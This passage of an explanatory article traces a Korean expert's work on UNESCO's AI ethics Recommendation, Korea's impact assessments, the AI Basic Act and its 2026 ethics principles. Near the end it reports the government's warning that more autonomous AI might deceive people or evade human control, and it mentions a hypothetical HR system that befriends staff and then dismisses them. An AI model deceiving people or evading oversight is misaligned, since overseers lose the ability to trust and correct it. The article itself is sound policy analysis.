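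The experts took the same approach to defining AI. They declined to give a single definition, because it would have to change with the technology. Instead, they described systems that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour". The phrase is close to Yi's idea of unfamiliar AI, although there is no sign that he supplied it. The description easily covers ChatGPT, which appeared two years after the experts finished.

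Adaptive governance was a compromise both sides could accept, because it let a country pass strict laws at once or begin with voluntary codes. Its weakness is that a government can always say it needs to wait and see. Anyone who wants self-regulation to come first, as Yi did, also needs a way to tell when it has failed.

### A concern the other experts did not share

Yi was also concerned with broadening the technical mindset of engineers, but he told the Rathenau Instituut that none of the other 23 experts saw this as a real priority. He said they recognised the problem but did not seem to have examples from their own countries. He thought the habit of turning everything into an optimisation problem might be slightly characteristic of South Korea.

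The drafts are consistent with his account. In UNESCO's May draft, the experts wrote that the education of AI engineers and computer scientists should make them aware of the social and ethical implications of AI. By September they had replaced this passage with general references to ethical reflection and responsible design.

The Recommendation did more to address his underlying worry. In UNESCO's September draft, the experts wanted public authorities to ask whether AI was appropriate before they asked which method to use. In the principles, the experts had written that people should justify their choice of AI method, and the governments later extended this to "the choice to use AI systems". Yi's group had finished its work by then, and nothing links him to the change, but it fits his example of the delinquency project. Under the adopted principle, the engineers would have had to explain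 why AI was a good way to deal with teenage delinquency before they chose anything to optimise.

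## What has he advised South Korea to do about AI?

Yi's advice to South Korea begins with the same delinquency project, which he described to the Rathenau Instituut in December 2020. At the time, the country was investing more than $2 billion in AI research and training and hoped to be among the top four countries in AI by 2022. The government also wanted AI to help care for the elderly, prevent crime and strengthen public safety. Yi's biggest concern was that engineers and officials would treat social problems like these as technical optimisation problems.

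He accepts that optimisation works well in some fields. A self-driving car, in his example, can react faster and more objectively than a human driver. But he worries that such successes will lead people to trust AI with every hard problem, including social conflicts, an idea he calls scary. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer car crashes would be better, and crashes are easy to count. Delinquency is harder to define, so the engineers worked on something easier to measure, the hours teenagers spend awake after midnight. If some teenagers stay up late and get into trouble because nobody is home in the evening, sending them to bed earlier would improve the engineers' number without preventing any of the trouble.

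Yi wants people and AI to work together, which he says is the only way to get the greatest benefits from AI. He doesn't explain how to divide the work, and a partnership is not always better than a machine alone. In chess, human players now add little or nothing to the best programs. But the rules of chess define the goal, and Yi's case is stronger where people disagree about the goal, as they do about what is best for teenagers. Software could look for patterns in the data, social researchers could test whether the patterns were causal, and parents, teenagers and officials could debate what to do.

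Yi also hopes that AI can teach people about their own biases, which is another reason for collaboration. He says that the writer Malcolm Gladwell, an opponent of racism, took part in an experiment in which his skin responded more strongly to black people than to white people. Yi was probably thinking of the Implicit Association Test, which Gladwell describes taking in *Blink* (2005) and which measures how quickly people sort words and faces. Either way, his point is that people absorb biases from their society without choosing to. AI can expose such a bias only if someone examines the system, so Yi's hope is a reason to keep looking for bias in AI, even though he warns against dwelling on it.

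Yi considered Korea strong in memory chips but not among the leaders in AI, and this middle position left it with divided interests over sharing the benefits of data. The question is also unsettled within Korea, where the government's *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026) still lists fair compensation for the data and creative works used to train AI as an open problem.

### UNESCO's two assessments

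In August 2024 the Korean National Commission for UNESCO published Yi's issue brief on how Korea was carrying out the Recommendation. UNESCO had released two tools for this in 2023, a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems.

During the consultation on the draft Recommendation, many governments agreed with the text but said they lacked the administrative capacity or money to act on it. Some did not know how to turn its principles into policies that suited their own societies. UNESCO therefore designed the readiness assessment, a questionnaire to find out what each country was missing.

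The questionnaire opens with five general questions, including whether the government has a plan for carrying out the Recommendation and which ministry is responsible for AI. Another is whether the government tells citizens when it sorts them into categories or uses automated decisions in public services. Yi reads this as a requirement to tell people even when the AI is plainly helping them. The rest covers 30 indicators, ranging from privacy law to computing capacity: eight legal, five social and cultural, ten scientific and educational, three economic and four technical. A team that includes UNESCO staff, the country's national commission and people from government, universities and business then writes a report on the gaps and how to fill them. Yi compares the result to consulting.

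The ethical impact assessment deals with one AI system at a time. Its first four chapters contain scoping questions, such as whether the use of AI is proportionate and who is responsible for the project. Seven more cover principles from the Recommendation, such as fairness, privacy, human oversight and literacy. Developers can use the assessment before release or afterwards, when some of the harm may already have happened. Yi thinks it is best used at the design stage. He notes that UNESCO criticises companies for releasing generative AI to the public as an experiment, without this kind of review.

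A country could do well on a readiness assessment and still produce a system that failed an ethical impact assessment. In the case of the delinquency project, a readiness assessment might find that Korea had a good privacy law and a capable regulator. An ethical impact assessment would examine the project itself, including whether the engineers needed to know where teenagers spent their time and whether anyone had consulted the teenagers.

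### Why he thought Korea could skip one of them

By Yi's count, Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal had completed the readiness assessment by August 2024, and 51 other countries were going through it. The Netherlands was about the only technologically advanced country among them. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and Korea had not taken part, and Yi thought they probably wouldn't, because they already had their own AI strategies and might find the assessment a nuisance if its conclusions contradicted those strategies. Korea had announced that it aimed to be one of the top three AI powers and planned to set up a national AI committee by the end of the year. Yi saw no pressing reason for Korea to take the assessment.

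This explains why governments avoid the assessment, but it is a weaker argument that they should. An assessment is most useful when it can reveal problems a government would rather not hear about. A rich country with an AI strategy could still easily fail the question about automated decisions in public services. Yi partly concedes the point later in the brief, when he suggests that Korea could use UNESCO's assessment, along with one from the World Bank, to see where it falls short. Perhaps he meant that Korean officials could work through the questions themselves without inviting a UNESCO team. That would be cheaper, but the officials would be assessing their own work. It is unclear whether Korea has since taken the formal assessment.

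As Yi had forecast, the government launched a National AI Committee in September 2024, and a successor, the National AI Strategy Committee, in September 2025. Article 7 of Korea's AI Basic Act now provides for the committee (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Yi had expected it to coordinate ethics and safety as well as research and industry. The committee works through twelve strategic areas in the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, including computing infrastructure, AI models, defence and regulatory reform. None of the twelve has ethics or safety in its title, although some of that work could fall under "AI basic society".

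### Three Korean assessments

Yi was more interested in the ethical impact assessment because Korea was already doing something similar. He describes three efforts, each run by a different public institute.

The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) drafted a framework for the science ministry in November 2023 and completed it in 2024. It covers products and services that people use, rather than AI techniques in general. The government chooses a service, analyses its background, judges the service against the ten core requirements of Korea's 2020 national AI ethics standards, and recommends policies. KISDI planned to try this on one service by the end of 2024. The framework also sorts a service's effects into positive and negative. Yi had criticised this habit in Korean technology assessment, but he doesn't repeat the objection in the brief.

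KISTEP had chosen "trustworthy and safe AI" as the subject of its 2024 technology assessment. Its assessments look at economic, legal, environmental and gender effects as well as ethical ones. The institute planned to focus on brain-related AI, medical AI and humanoid robots, whose effects ordinary people could easily picture. Yi expected the institute to combine expert analysis with public discussion.

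The third institute, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), studies the social effects of AI services under a separate law on digital technology. In 2023 it studied health care and finance through surveys and interviews with service providers and experts. For 2024 it planned to cover education and transport and to include the general public. The first round therefore left out the patients and borrowers assessed through these services, who might have reported different problems.

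Based on this work, Yi calls Korea a comparatively exemplary country, by any standard, in carrying out the Recommendation. That is generous, because he lists institutions and procedures, most of them new or still at the trial stage in 2024, and gives no case in which an assessment led a company to change its product. He is more careful about where the efforts came from. He says Korea developed them independently from 2020 onwards and used UNESCO's assessment as a reference.

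### Helping companies instead of scoring them

Yi's main proposal is for these assessments to act as a "helper" (도우미). Assessors would show a company where it falls short of increasingly strict international rules and how to improve, instead of giving it a score. He thinks the result matters less than what people do with it, and that the real aims are to help Korean organisations get better at AI ethics and help citizens understand AI better.

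There are practical reasons for this approach. A company that expects a public grade has reason to hide its problems, and a small one may not know how to fix them. A score can also lead to the mistake Yi saw in the delinquency project, since a company can improve its score without improving its product. But help works only if the company wants it. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic software works badly for older women, and fixing it would cost more than the supplier expects to lose in sales, advice alone will not get it fixed.

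Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean campaign group, argues in a January 2026 interview with Kim Seong-i that people affected by AI, such as cancer patients and job applicants, should have rights whether or not they use the system. These include a right to an explanation. Chang wants affected people to take part in impact assessments, and wants the National Human Rights Commission involved because the science ministry tends to see AI from industry's point of view. The argument is not directed at Yi, but it exposes a gap in the helper model, in which the assessor works mainly for the company.

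Yi could accept much of this, since he has long argued for public participation in technology assessment. The two approaches could also work together, with companies getting confidential advice while they design a system and people having enforceable rights once it starts to affect them. In the brief, though, he says much more about what companies need than about what someone can do when a company ignores the advice.

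### Rules that keep rivals out

Yi also advised lawmakers on the AI Basic Act, which was still before the National Assembly when he wrote. He wanted it to reflect UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and the World Bank's assessment of digital government. He urged caution about requirements that exist only in Korea, because they would make compliance more expensive for Korean companies than for their foreign competitors. A Korean start-up that sells software in Europe already has to meet European rules, so a similar law at home adds fairly little to its costs.

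In the same brief, Yi raises a difficulty for this advice, suggesting that the largest AI companies may benefit from strict international rules. They would prefer no rules, but they can afford to meet strict requirements that their smaller rivals cannot. He calls this "kicking away the ladder". He also offers a less calculating explanation: companies that expect regulation anyway may join the discussions early to steer them towards rules they can accept. In his view, this helps explain why OpenAI and others accept "appropriate" regulation while opposing "excessive" regulation.

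If large American companies help write international rules that protect them from competition, a country that copies those rules may hold back its own start-ups. Yi doesn't discuss this risk. A country could try to be present when the rules are written, as Korea was when it co-hosted the second international AI summit with Britain in May 2024. It could also reserve the heaviest duties for large companies or dangerous systems.

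### The AI Basic Act in practice

South Korea enacted the law in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide by the law firm Shin & Kim, the law applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must meet transparency and safety requirements when they provide generative, "high-impact" or especially powerful AI, and the government can fine them or order corrections. High-impact AI includes systems in health care, finance, transport and critical infrastructure, according to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim discusses South Korea’s new AI Basic Act*.

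The Act provides for impact assessments, as Yi had hoped, but no evidence links this to his brief. The Act also serves partly as a helper. Kim (2026), a legal scholar writing in the *Dong-A Law Review*, finds that the Act defines its targets too abstractly, that companies' duties are not really binding, and that regulators have too little power to supervise and enforce. Kim recommends stronger penalties and closer alignment with international norms. On Kim's reading, the Act falls short of the alignment Yi wanted, mainly because it is weaker than the European Union's law.

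Businesses had the opposite worry. Jeon (2025), in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a report for a free-market think tank, found that companies welcomed clearer rules but feared that officials would apply the vague term "high-impact" too broadly. Days before the law took effect, Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026) urged the government to prevent confusion for businesses. Korea would be the first country to put a comprehensive AI law into full operation, since the European Union had legislated earlier but was phasing in its requirements.

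This resembles the situation Yi had warned about, except that the Act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in Korea, so Korean companies do not carry the burden alone. The burden is still heavier for a company that does most of its business in Korea than for one that does little there. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes growing support for debating amendments as soon as the law took effect, because its drafters could not have fully foreseen how fast AI would develop. Supporters of adaptive governance, including Yi, would expect such revisions.

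Civic groups object to the Act for other reasons. Chang thinks its biggest fault is that it exempts hospitals and businesses that merely use AI. If an employer bought a personnel system like the one Yi imagined, which chats kindly with staff and then dismisses them, the supplier would have duties under the Act but the employer might not. Korean CSOs' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations* calls the law biased towards industry. A member of the coalition AI Civil Action, interviewed in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’*, complains that the ministry excluded civil society from the law-making. That complaint should trouble Yi, who had told the Rathenau Instituut that Korean governments knew they had to consult the public.

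### Which way did international regulation go?

When Yi advised South Korea to follow the international framework, he assumed that there would be one. He wrote in 2024 that some regulation was now a given. The United States had issued an executive order on AI in 2023, the European Parliament had passed the AI Act, and governments and large companies were meeting at international summits. He expected the summits to continue.

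The international AI summits continued in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. As Jeon reports, Donald Trump had by then revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and turned to deregulation, and some European governments were giving more weight to industry. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Yi was right that regulation would not disappear, but in 2025 it was hard to identify an international framework for Korean lawmakers to follow.

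The direction was less clear by the end of 2026. In *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*, Park Sang-hyuk (2026) interviewed Jeon Chang-bae, head of a Korean AI ethics association. Jeon says Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and calls for a central body to think about safety. Yi had expected the national committee to cover safety, among other things. If Jeon's comparison is right, Korea has less reason than it did in 2024 to worry about burdens that fall only on its own companies.

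### AI literacy and the principles of 2026

Yi's last proposal in the brief is that Korea adopt a broader idea of AI literacy, in which people learn what AI cannot do and how to check its results as well as how to use it. He thought Korean educators, who take up new technology readily, were paying most attention to its advantages. The Recommendation had also called for educating users and officials, which some people might have found grandiose in 2021, before ChatGPT began giving millions of people fluent answers, some of them false. Officials can hardly ask whether a job needs AI if they don't understand what the supplier is selling. Yi mentions a 2022 American law that requires AI training for government employees, including those who buy technology.

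The government has since moved in this direction. Under its new ethics principles, which replace the 2020 standards, public bodies should provide literacy education suited to different groups, and users should check AI's output and remember that it may reflect their own preferences. Money Today (2026) reported that the government now treats both users and the companies that make AI as responsible for its ethical use. The ministry also plans teaching materials for students and the public, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026).

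The drafters also adopted two ideas that Yi had singled out in the Recommendation, the "AI actor" and the whole life cycle of a system. Both are now common in international documents, so they are weak evidence that he influenced the drafters. MLex's *South Korea starts drafting AI ethics principles to overhaul 2020 guidelines* (2026) reported that the ministry set up an expert group in March 2026 to help with the drafting, but it is not known whether Yi belonged to it. The government has gone further than he did in 2018 on one point, warning that more autonomous AI might intentionally deceive people or evade human control.

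The principles are voluntary. Choi Woo-seok, an official at the ministry, told a seminar in August 2026 that no further regulation would be necessary if people followed them properly. His position resembles Yi's preference for trying self-regulation first and shares its weakness, since Choi did not say how the government would know that voluntary compliance had failed. At the same seminar, Kim Kyung-hoon of the internet company Kakao objected to a draft provision on disclosing training data, fearing that it could influence later legislation. The transparency principle in the final text does not mention training data.
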